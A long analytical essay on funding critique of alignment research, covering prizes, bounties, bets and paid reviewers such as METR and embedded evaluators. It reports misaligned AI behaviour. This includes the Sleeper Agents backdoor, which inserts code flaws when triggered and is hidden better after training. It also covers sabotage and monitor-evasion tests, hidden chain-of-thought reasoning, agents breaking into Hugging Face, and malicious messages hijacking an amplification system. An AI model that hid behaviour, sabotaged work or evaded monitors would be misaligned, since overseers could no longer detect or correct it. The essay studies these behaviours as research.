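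Asking fifteen people to check a paper thoroughly and separately would cost far more, but not everyone in a group needs to be independent. In the cascade model, if the person in position *t* ignores earlier verdicts with probability *c*/*t*, for a suitable constant *c*, the chance of error falls towards zero as the group grows, even though later people do less and less independent checking. An editor could approximate this by occasionally sending a paper that everyone already accepts to a new reviewer who can't see the earlier assessments.

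### Saying what one thinks and why

A person who defers can still report what they thought beforehand. A reader might write, "I can't see how step three follows, but given the author's record I'm probably missing something." This is honest, is unlikely to embarrass them, and lets the three readers in the earlier example discover one another. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* offers similar wording for forecasts, including for people who have no independent view and don't know whom to trust. TsviBT adds that naming the person one relies on gives critics a particular argument to examine instead of a vague consensus.

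*Dangers of deference* explains that when people in a group pass on borrowed opinions as their own, others count the same evidence several times. People who expect to defer whatever they find also have less reason to look for new evidence. One commenter proposed deferring about what is worth investigating instead of what is true. A junior researcher would then treat a famous colleague's surprising claim as a reason to read the argument closely rather than skip the confusing part.

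The distinction is harder to keep at work, where employees have to follow plans they may disagree with. Cotton-Barratt thinks effective altruists are too reluctant to ask openly for obedience and pressure people to agree instead, which does more damage to those people's beliefs. He would rather an employee carry out the manager's plan while mentioning that another one looks better. This lets employees keep disagreeing openly, provided the manager doesn't punish them for it.

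He also puts much of the responsibility on the people others defer to. They can invite criticism, as Paul Christiano did when he offered money for problems with his own approach. But readers who are convinced that they are the ones making the mistake won't respond to an invitation to point out errors. TsviBT says he told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer, and he still considers deference a serious problem in the field. Senior authors might learn more by asking readers to list every step they couldn't follow, because readers can admit confusion without claiming to have found a mistake.

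## Prizes and bounties for finding faults

Some authors have offered money to anyone who can find a fault in their work, usually through a contest. Entrants risk working for nothing, because the judge pays only for the entries they like best, whereas a journal that promises a fee owes it to everyone who delivers an acceptable review. A bounty is a little safer for the critic because the sponsor says in advance what kind of fault qualifies, but a critic who searches carefully and finds none still isn't paid.

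Suppose a sponsor offers $5,000 for the best critique of a paper, and 50 equally able people enter. Each has a 2% chance of winning, so an entry is worth $100 on average. If a critique takes 20 hours to write, the expected pay is $5 an hour. At the academic wage that Aczel and colleagues used, those 20 hours are worth nearly $1,400. Someone motivated purely by money would therefore enter only if they expected at most two rivals.

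The sponsor gets 1,000 hours of work for $5,000, although much of it may be wasted because many entrants will find the same fault. The same money would pay for only three or four commissioned critiques, but the sponsor could choose the critics and give each a different part of the paper.

Entrants differ in ability, and one with a one in four chance of winning can expect $1,250, or $62.50 an hour, which is close to the academic wage. Contests therefore suit people who are confident, who would have written the critique anyway, or whose time somebody else is paying for. The AI Alignment Prize, a contest for alignment research of any kind, received more than 40 entries in the last two months of 2017, according to *From Announcement*. Its organizers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, were so pleased that they tripled the prize money to $15,000 and divided it among six winners, but that is still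 less than $375 per entry. After 16 awards over several rounds, one observer could not find a winner with a full-time job outside alignment. He had not entered because he thought an entry that could win would take him about a month.

### Christiano's prize for objections to his own proposal

In early 2018 Paul Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed. In this approach, called iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among many copies of an AI assistant. A developer trains a new assistant to imitate the whole group, then repeats the process with the new assistant. Christiano hoped the assistants would remain "corrigible" as they became more capable, meaning roughly that they would keep helping people and accept correction.

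Entrants to *Prize for probable problems* had to post a link in the comments by 20 April, and could submit work they had already published. Christiano would divide the money among his favourite one to three entries, and wrote, "I make no promise that my decisions will be defensible." He already knew of plenty of possible problems, so he mainly wanted critics to take one and show that all the natural ways to fix it fail. When a reader asked for examples, he linked to arguments that predated the prize and had made him lower his goals or give up on a line of research, none of which used advanced mathematics.

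Christiano awarded Wei Dai $5,000 for a post arguing that an assistant may have trouble learning corrigibility if it only sees small pieces of a task. The award also covered the discussion before and after the post. ODYSSEY's organisers later considered paying for whole exchanges too.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for part of one comment. Christiano had hoped to protect the system from malicious messages by limiting how much each assistant could see. Langlois pointed out that simple parts often combine by accident into something that can run any program, so a malicious message might take control of the whole system without corrupting any one assistant. William Saunders added that the limit could even make such an attack harder to notice, since no assistant would see much of it. Saunders won the remaining $2,000 for a post that clearly explained a known difficulty, so an entry did not have to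 be original to win.

In the same comment, Langlois also objected that the approach had no clear advantage over simpler designs. This objection won no prize, and another reader thought it partly rested on a misunderstanding. Christiano had warned entrants that his ideas might be hard to refute even if they were completely wrong, because he had not explained them well. He did not want anyone to count a lack of refutations as evidence for them.

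Afterwards he said the entries had helped clarify his thinking and shown him where to explain his research better. He did not say that any had persuaded him to change or abandon the approach. He got a few good objections and some advice on his writing for $10,000, which seems a fair return for a researcher planning to spend years on an idea.

Christiano knew better than anyone which objections he had already considered, so he was well placed to recognize a new one. But an author with a blind spot may reject an entry that correctly identifies it. He reduced this risk by having people post their entries publicly, so a good objection could convince other readers even if he never replied to it.

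### Contests with outside judges

AI-Plans.com, a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, has run critique contests judged by people who did not write the plans. *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* announced the first, in August 2023, with a prize fund of $500. A critique had to represent the plan correctly to score well. The organisers doubled the fund to $1,000 for the next contest and offered $400 for first place.

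The third contest, in December, lasted three days. *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* lists Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind among its judges. According to *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*, the judges did not see the entrants' names, which protected newcomers from the bias that Huber and colleagues found in their experiment with the Nobel laureate. The organisers' funding page, *AI-Plans.com*, reports more than 110 submissions to the contests.

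These prizes are too small to pay for anyone's time. If people submit 40 critiques for $1,000 in prizes, the average payment is $25 per critique. Most entrants probably wanted practice or the chance to have a well-known researcher read their work.

The organisers of one contest had more trouble finding judges than entrants. They received more than 40 critiques, narrowed them to 11, and then had to appeal for help in *Looking for judges for critiques of alignment plans*. A judge who spent half an hour on each of 40 critiques would need 20 hours, enough time to write a careful critique of their own. A contest can therefore use up the expert attention it was meant to supplement. The organisers planned to pass the judges' main points on to the plans' authors, but there seems to be no public account of an author changing a plan as a result.

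LessWrong has also paid for critique through its annual review. For the first one, which covered posts from 2018, the site's team offered up to $2,000 for the best reviews, whether favourable or hostile. Users had nominated the posts under review, so the money went towards checking work people valued.

### Bets with the authors of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its authors offered bounties for criticism and asked sceptics to bet against them. Several of the bets appear in the project's round-up of reactions to the scenario.

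In one $100 bet, the authors win if AI systems reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and a sceptic wins if they don't. Guillermo Rauch, a software executive, will decide who wins. A sceptic who is 60% confident of winning can expect to gain $20, after waiting more than three years.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, accepted much worse odds when he bet that by April 2028 the scenario would look less accurate than an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit will win $100 if he is right and lose $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89% sure. The judges will come from a list of three people and the three best AI models at the time. The AI Futures Project wanted more bets but worried that most of the offers depended on whether AI progress would suddenly accelerate in 2027 or 2028.

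With an outside judge, the authors cannot declare themselves right, and a bet costs overconfident people on either side money. But a bet on an event does not test the reasoning behind a forecast. A forecaster with a faulty model may still get the date right, and a critic who found the fault would then lose the bet.

titotal found several faults of this kind in the model behind the scenario's dates. Eli Lifland, who helped to build the model, checked a draft of the critique for factual mistakes. He disagreed with titotal about method but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up. One commenter later pointed out that the project had published a new model in December 2025. This is more than most critics achieve, but it is not good evidence for bounties, since titotal writes mainly for fun and might well have written the critique without one.

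### Funders who pay people to disagree with them

The largest prizes have come from funders who wanted to test their own beliefs. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Of the 341 entries, 31 shared $120,000 in prizes, an average of about $350 per entry submitted. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes for a critical review of Ajeya Cotra's report on when powerful AI will arrive. Haydn Belfield won a smaller prize for using the history of nuclear weapons to warn people working on AI that they may wrongly believe they are in an arms race.

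While the contest was still open, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that its rules favoured criticism that the effective altruism movement would find comfortable. In his view, entrants had to accept most of the movement's assumptions and then suggest how to pursue its goals better. The organisers had invited people to restate outsiders' objections for readers inside the movement, which answers part of the complaint. But critics still had to make their objections acceptable to the people they were criticising.

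Scott Alexander, another writer, replied that Mowshowitz had it backwards. He argued that members of a movement often enjoy sweeping criticism, because it makes them feel open-minded and blames nobody in particular, but hate to hear that a specific person's project does not work. The top prizes partly support both writers. They went to specific, potentially embarrassing critiques of Cotra's report and of the charity evaluator GiveWell's calculations, but neither critique questioned whether the movement was pursuing the right goals.

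Later that year the Future Fund, part of the FTX Foundation, tried to define success more exactly. It published its own probabilities and offered $500,000 for analysis that moved one of them past a stated threshold.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers a catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
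| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. For the first two claims, a critic could win by making the fund's staff either more worried or less, so nobody had to guess which answer they would prefer. But the staff still decided who won, because only they could say whether they had changed their minds. A critic who persuaded them to lower their estimate of the danger from 15% to 8% would have nearly halved it and still not won the $500,000. FTX collapsed before the contest closed.

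Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, with two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to an essay arguing that investors do not expect very powerful AI within 30 years, and the other to an argument by Quintin Pope that human evolution is no evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outgrow its alignment. Two essays won $37,500 each, one of which put the chance of deceptive AI below 1% by default. The foundation also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the study in which successful forecasters remained much less worried than specialists.

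Open Philanthropy therefore paid well for arguments that the danger it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on is smaller or further away than it thinks. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Mowshowitz's complaint. However, the awards alone do not show whether the essays changed any of its grants.

### ERROR, a bounty for mistakes in published papers

The best-documented bounty for research, ERROR, is outside alignment. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, started it with colleagues in February 2024 to check influential papers, mostly in psychology. It has a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs until January 2028, according to the university's *ERROR* page. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (August 2024) describes the pay scale.

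| Who is paid | For what | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking a paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Errors found, with more for serious ones | Up to 2,500 |
| Author | Providing data and answering questions | 250 |
| Author | A review that finds only minor errors or none | 250 |

ERROR pays reviewers at least $285 even if they find nothing, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*. This combines a fee with a bounty, so reviewers take much less risk than people who enter a contest. ERROR also pays authors 250 francs, which gives them some reason to cooperate but will not persuade anyone who fears for their reputation.

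The team wanted to check 100 papers in four years, which left an average of 2,500 francs for each. A review that found only minor errors would cost up to 1,500 francs plus a small bonus, while one that found a very serious error could cost 3,750. The budget would therefore run out early if most papers had serious errors.

So far the team has had enough money but too few willing authors and qualified reviewers. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and had their authors' agreement to review only 17. Many other authors never answered, had lost their data or said they could not legally share it. Elson's colleague Ian Hussey told Nature that a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than a paper's authors. People with the right skills are often doctoral students or postdocs, who could harm their careers by finding fault with a senior researcher's work.

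ERROR's first report, in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Russ Poldrack of Stanford checked the paper and found only minor errors. Wessel then ran his own simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one error the review had missed. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, an interview with both men, cites Elson's warning that a missed error can lead a subfield to pursue dead-end research questions.

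A more serious case followed in January, when ERROR (2025) announced that Will Lowe had found a major error in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues. The paper had linked racial bias in a region to police use of lethal force there. The error affected one of its main conclusions, and ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. Hehman discussed the error openly, and other researchers praised him for doing so. One of them thought the paper had made the common statistical mistake of trying to control for population by dividing the outcome by it.

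By July 2025 the team had published four reviews, according to *The ERROR project*, Elson's post on a statistics blog. At that pace it would finish about 11 by January 2028, not 100. Finding one major error in four papers also doesn't show how common such errors are, because the sample is tiny and authors who suspected a problem could refuse to take part. In their 2026 talk *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues said they still hoped to estimate the value of paid error-checking compared with its cost.

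A reader of the blog suggested that an author could plant a mistake and share the bounty with a friend who "found" it. Elson's team replied that it reviews only papers that have already become influential, and does not let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Few people would put an error in an important paper and wait years for a share of a few thousand francs. Bounties on new forum posts would make the trick more tempting, because posts take less work to write and harm the author less if they are wrong.

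### Checkable errors and disputed assumptions

ERROR mostly pays people to find mistakes that others can confirm, such as faulty code, misreported statistics and inaccurate citations. Christiano and the Future Fund wanted to hear about mistaken assumptions. Such criticism is harder to reward because the critic has to persuade the judge that the assumption is wrong.

Suppose a critique costs its writer *c*. The writer has a probability *p* of finding a real fault, and the judge has a probability *q* of accepting it. A bounty of *B* is worth pursuing for the money only if

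*p* × *q* × *B* > *c*

Suppose a critique costs $1,400 and has a one in four chance of finding a fault. If the fault is a wrong line in a proof, almost any competent judge will accept it, so *q*, the chance of acceptance, is close to 1 and the bounty must exceed $5,600. If the fault is a doubtful premise that the author has defended for years, *q* might be one in five, and the bounty must exceed $28,000. Even then, a critic must trust the judge to be fair, so an outside judge may attract more critics than a larger prize would.

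Software companies have the most experience with bounties, and their bounties work largely because a security flaw can usually be demonstrated. Even so, they receive many bad reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) collected 9,942 reports from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and 1,400 (14%) were invalid. The proportion can be much higher. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty because too many people were sending false reports written by AI. An alignment researcher who offered $1,000 per fault today could expect hundreds of plausible objections from chatbots, and would have to read them all or pay somebody else to.

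Economic research on software bounties suggests that raising the reward by 10% increases the number of valid reports by only 1% to 2%, since most security researchers are not mainly motivated by money. If critics of alignment research are similar, a sponsor may do better to spend extra money on judges than on larger prizes.

*The case for a bug bounty in ML*, a personal blog post, proposes a bounty for finding errors in machine-learning papers and notes that ERROR's rules were designed for psychology. The ERROR team has applied for money to extend its checks to AI research. Such a bounty would suit some of the critiques that alignment researchers have written without pay. For example, the missing scores in the min-p paper were a matter of fact, so a sponsor could have paid someone for discovering that they were missing without deciding which method was better.

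A sponsor could also offer a prize for the part of a conceptual dispute that can be checked. Someone who believed in coherence theorems, for example, could have offered $5,000 for the exact statement of a theorem with the required conclusion, including every assumption. Anyone with the right training could have checked an entry, and if nobody had claimed the money after several years, readers would have had some reason to doubt that such a theorem existed. Whether advanced AI systems will satisfy a theorem's assumptions would still be a matter of judgement, and the money is better spent on a careful review of that question.

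## Employing people to find faults in alignment research

When an employer pays a critic a salary, the employer takes the risk that a careful search will find nothing. Unlike someone who lives on bounties, the critic loses no income by reporting that a result held up. Salaried critics can also sign confidentiality agreements, read unpublished material, and improve with practice. But they depend on their employer, which may be the organisation whose work they are supposed to criticise.

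AI companies already use many red-teamers, most of whom attack models. They might try to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, and anyone can see whether the attempt worked. A red-teamer of research looks for faults in studies and in arguments that a system is safe. Suppose a company reports that its model passed every test for deception. Someone attacking the model would look for a prompt that makes it deceive a user, while a critic of the research would ask whether the tests could have caught a deceptive model, especially one that can recognise a test.

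### A team inside the company

In January 2024 Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, to red-team the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations and demonstrate by experiment how they could fail. The team's first big project was the paper *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. One method, which provokes bad behaviour in order to penalise it, taught some models to hide the behaviour better. The experiment shows that a company can't count on those methods to remove such behaviour, but not that ordinary training would produce it, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

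The team later gained a more formal role. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) explained that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks, now required an internal review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025, together with an internal review by Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler and an outside review.

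Both reviews accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews. They say drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of the threats, and supported changes to how the company trains models that were meant to make the models' written reasoning easier to monitor. They don't say which changes were due to the internal team.

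Anthropic pays the team's salaries and decides what it can release. The company removed confidential passages from both the internal review and the report before publication. An internal team may therefore find faults that outsiders never hear about, which helps the company but not the rest of the field.

### Outside reviewers of a company's safety report

METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and assesses the risks, carried out the outside review from 20 August to 28 October 2025. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted draft and the internal review, questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. To check for misrepresentation, it also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, but it had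 interviewed only one by the time it published the review.

The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This mattered because the report relied partly on reading that reasoning, and a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the public version could have asked the same question but couldn't have required Anthropic to investigate.

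An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, although a few issues in the final version were new. Anthropic checked the review before publication because of a non-disclosure agreement. METR says that Anthropic asked for no changes and that the check was meant only to catch confidential information.

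Private access makes some criticism harder for other people to follow. While reviewing the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR sent more than two dozen questions and dropped or softened some objections after seeing the answers. One objection concerned a test of whether the model can complete a harmful side task without attracting attention. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic privately admitted to methodological problems with the test and thought the model had probably scored too high. This made the reviewers slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes. They published that exchange, but readers have to take their word for objections they withdrew because of confidential information.

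METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a small survey of how employees used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The reviewers wrote that they would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. They accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

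Anthropic doesn't pay for these reviews. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, and most of its funding comes from donations. AI companies do give it free use of their models, which would otherwise be a large expense.

### Reviewers commissioned by a funder

Open Philanthropy used a simpler arrangement for *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by one of its employees. It asked a range of people to review the draft, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Nate Soares, David Thorstad and the philosopher of physics David Wallace. The report divided the argument for worrying about misaligned AI into six premises, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied them to get a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

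The reviewers didn't need access to confidential material, since the whole argument was in the report. They could decide whether to make their comments public. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to ten named reviews and two anonymous ones, some with Carlsmith's replies, and summarises each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in that form. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have disclosed what, if anything, it paid the reviewers.

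The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 70%. This disagreement is useful to readers who might otherwise have taken 5% as the field's considered opinion. The report links to the reviews on its first page, so readers can easily find the objections.

Some reviewers objected to the argument's structure. Six steps that are each 60% likely have less than a 5% chance of all happening, so a long list of conditions can make an outcome look improbable even if none of them seems doubtful. Soares thought it might be more natural to list the ways humanity could fail than the conditions a catastrophe requires. Eli Lifland, whose review Carlsmith added in 2022, similarly argued that Carlsmith should have asked whether humanity would reach a situation in which a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, rather than whether it would avoid one. He thought the report's framing might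 lead Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers to underestimate the risk. If he is right, the estimates of a dozen reviewers who filled in the same six probabilities were less independent than they looked, because the same framing influenced them.

Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% about a year after the report came out. Some reviewers had favored a higher estimate and others a lower one, so the change doesn't show that any of them persuaded him.

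### A paid red team in psychology

Psychologists tried a temporary version of the job in 2020. Nicholas Coles had a draft paper on whether smiling makes people happier or whether participants in such experiments just report what they think the researchers expect. Daniël Lakens and Leo Tiokhin offered $3,000 for a red team to find its faults. They paid five critics $200 each and promised to give charity $100 for every new critical problem, up to a total of $2,000. Another psychologist, Ruben Arslan, was the neutral arbiter who decided which problems were critical.

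The red team raised roughly a hundred problems, and Arslan judged about 20 of them critical. In response, Coles and his co-authors reworked the research before it appeared in a journal under a new title. Most published critiques don't change the paper they criticize. It probably helped that this paper was still a draft, because authors can admit a mistake in a draft without retracting anything.

The trial was cheap, at about $150 per critical problem, and its total cost was close to what the Alignment Journal expects to spend on reviewing one paper. But $200 buys less than three hours of work at US academic wages, so the critics were partly volunteers. The bonus went to charity, so they couldn't profit personally by exaggerating a fault, though they may still have enjoyed raising money. The trial covered one paper, whose authors wanted to be criticised, and had no comparison group of ordinary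 reviewers. Nobody seems to have repeated it with alignment research.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's reviewers worked from documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

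Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the company's own staff may have been using it long before then. The Hugging Face incident arose earlier in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have prevented it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether anyone monitors every copy of the model, and testers can't learn that by questioning a chatbot. Apollo Research is not neutral here, because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself.

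Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

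On 16 November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators. The table shows what the main evaluators at the two companies have agreed to do.

| Evaluator | Host | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
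| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
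| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's task is the closest to reviewing research. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which means asking whether OpenAI has good grounds for its claims. Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help with the research. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the extra help and considers all four evaluators credible.

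He also argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

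Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that nobody could read the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

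Employees may also decide that talking isn't worth the risk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on employees to point out problems will learn less if those employees think they could be fired for talking.

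### Whether a paid critic can stay independent

Salaried critics inside a company have the clearest conflict of interest. Many Anthropic employees own shares in the company. Suppose someone on an internal review team has $2 million in shares and expects a damaging review to lower the shares' value by 1%. They would expect to lose $20,000 by writing it, and it might also cause trouble with colleagues. A reader on an alignment forum raised this problem with a researcher who was joining Anthropic, and argued that people who assess a company's models shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if they find the models unsafe.

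Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard better than it used to. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR's current page rules out donations from employees of frontier companies. The independence of Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is harder to defend. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have signed an open letter against such commercial ties.

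Social ties can compromise an evaluator's independence as much as money can. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a building that also hosted some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if the independence rules for accountants applied to it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

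The objection about authority seems right, and a promise not to veto publication only partly answers it. The evidence on capture is more mixed. METR endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three of the reviews described above. A captured reviewer would have done so, but so would an honest one if the risk was low. METR also published specific, embarrassing criticisms, including one about the miscounted survey answer. A reviewer anxious to please would have raised these privately. A harder test would come if METR concluded before a release that a model was too dangerous. These reviews couldn't provide that test, because METR published them when customers were already using the models.

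Companies also choose their evaluators, so a company that disliked a review could pick a different evaluator next time. A funder could weaken evaluators' incentive to please the company by paying for several years of reviews and choosing the reviewers itself, while the company agreed only to give them access. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators still need a viable way to pay for their work. Donations let METR avoid taking the companies' money, but most donors to AI safety belong to the same small community as the people METR reviews.

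### Full-time and part-time critics

The Alignment Journal's founders think nobody should review full time. They would like researchers to spend at most a quarter of their working hours on reviewing, and they worry about reviewers who stop doing their own research. Someone who hasn't run an experiment for five years may keep asking for checks that no longer make sense, or miss a new way for a result to go wrong.

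METR's reviews support the founders' reasoning, though not their exact limit. The reviewers distrusted Anthropic's survey partly because METR had found in earlier research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. They could also compare the company's claims about what its models could do with METR's own measurements. Anthropic's stress-testing team likewise runs experiments as well as reviewing documents, and few people in either group spend all their time reading other people's work.

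A quarter of an 1,800-hour working year is 450 hours, enough for 22 critiques that take 20 hours each. Few people would need to do that many. If each of the 645 technical safety staff in the 2025 count spent 5% of their time on critique, they could write about 2,900 a year, more than three times the output of ten full-time critics. As a group, they would also know many more specialisms. But they would all have to be persuaded or paid, and some would be bad at it.

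Some reviews are hard to do part-time. METR's pilot review took about ten weeks, and its staff had to learn confidential details, follow up on evasive or incomplete answers, and remember what the company had told them before. A researcher who came in one day a week would spend much of it catching up. Part-time reviewers are therefore practical for papers, but reviews of a company's confidential information need people who work on little else for a few months.

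Either way, critics could have been doing other research. Barnes says that METR's work is limited mainly by a shortage of excellent researchers, and that AI companies' rapidly rising pay makes recruitment harder. METR's staff now includes Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts many people in the field relied on, and Rif A. Saurous, who wrote one of the Alignment Journal's first reviewer abstracts. Both could presumably produce new work instead. Somebody who hires for METR has argued that the field loses little, because only two or three of METR's employees at the time had come from full-time technical safety jobs. Another forum user disagreed, having recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had spent years working on safety projects or looking for them.

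How much research is lost by employing someone to find faults depends on what they would otherwise have done. A researcher with an original and promising idea should probably pursue it, while one who would have written another paper on a crowded topic may do more good by checking the existing ones. Statisticians, auditors and academics from neighbouring fields could take some of these jobs without drawing anyone away from alignment research, although they would need time to learn the field. A funder could test applicants on a draft with known faults and hire those who find the most.
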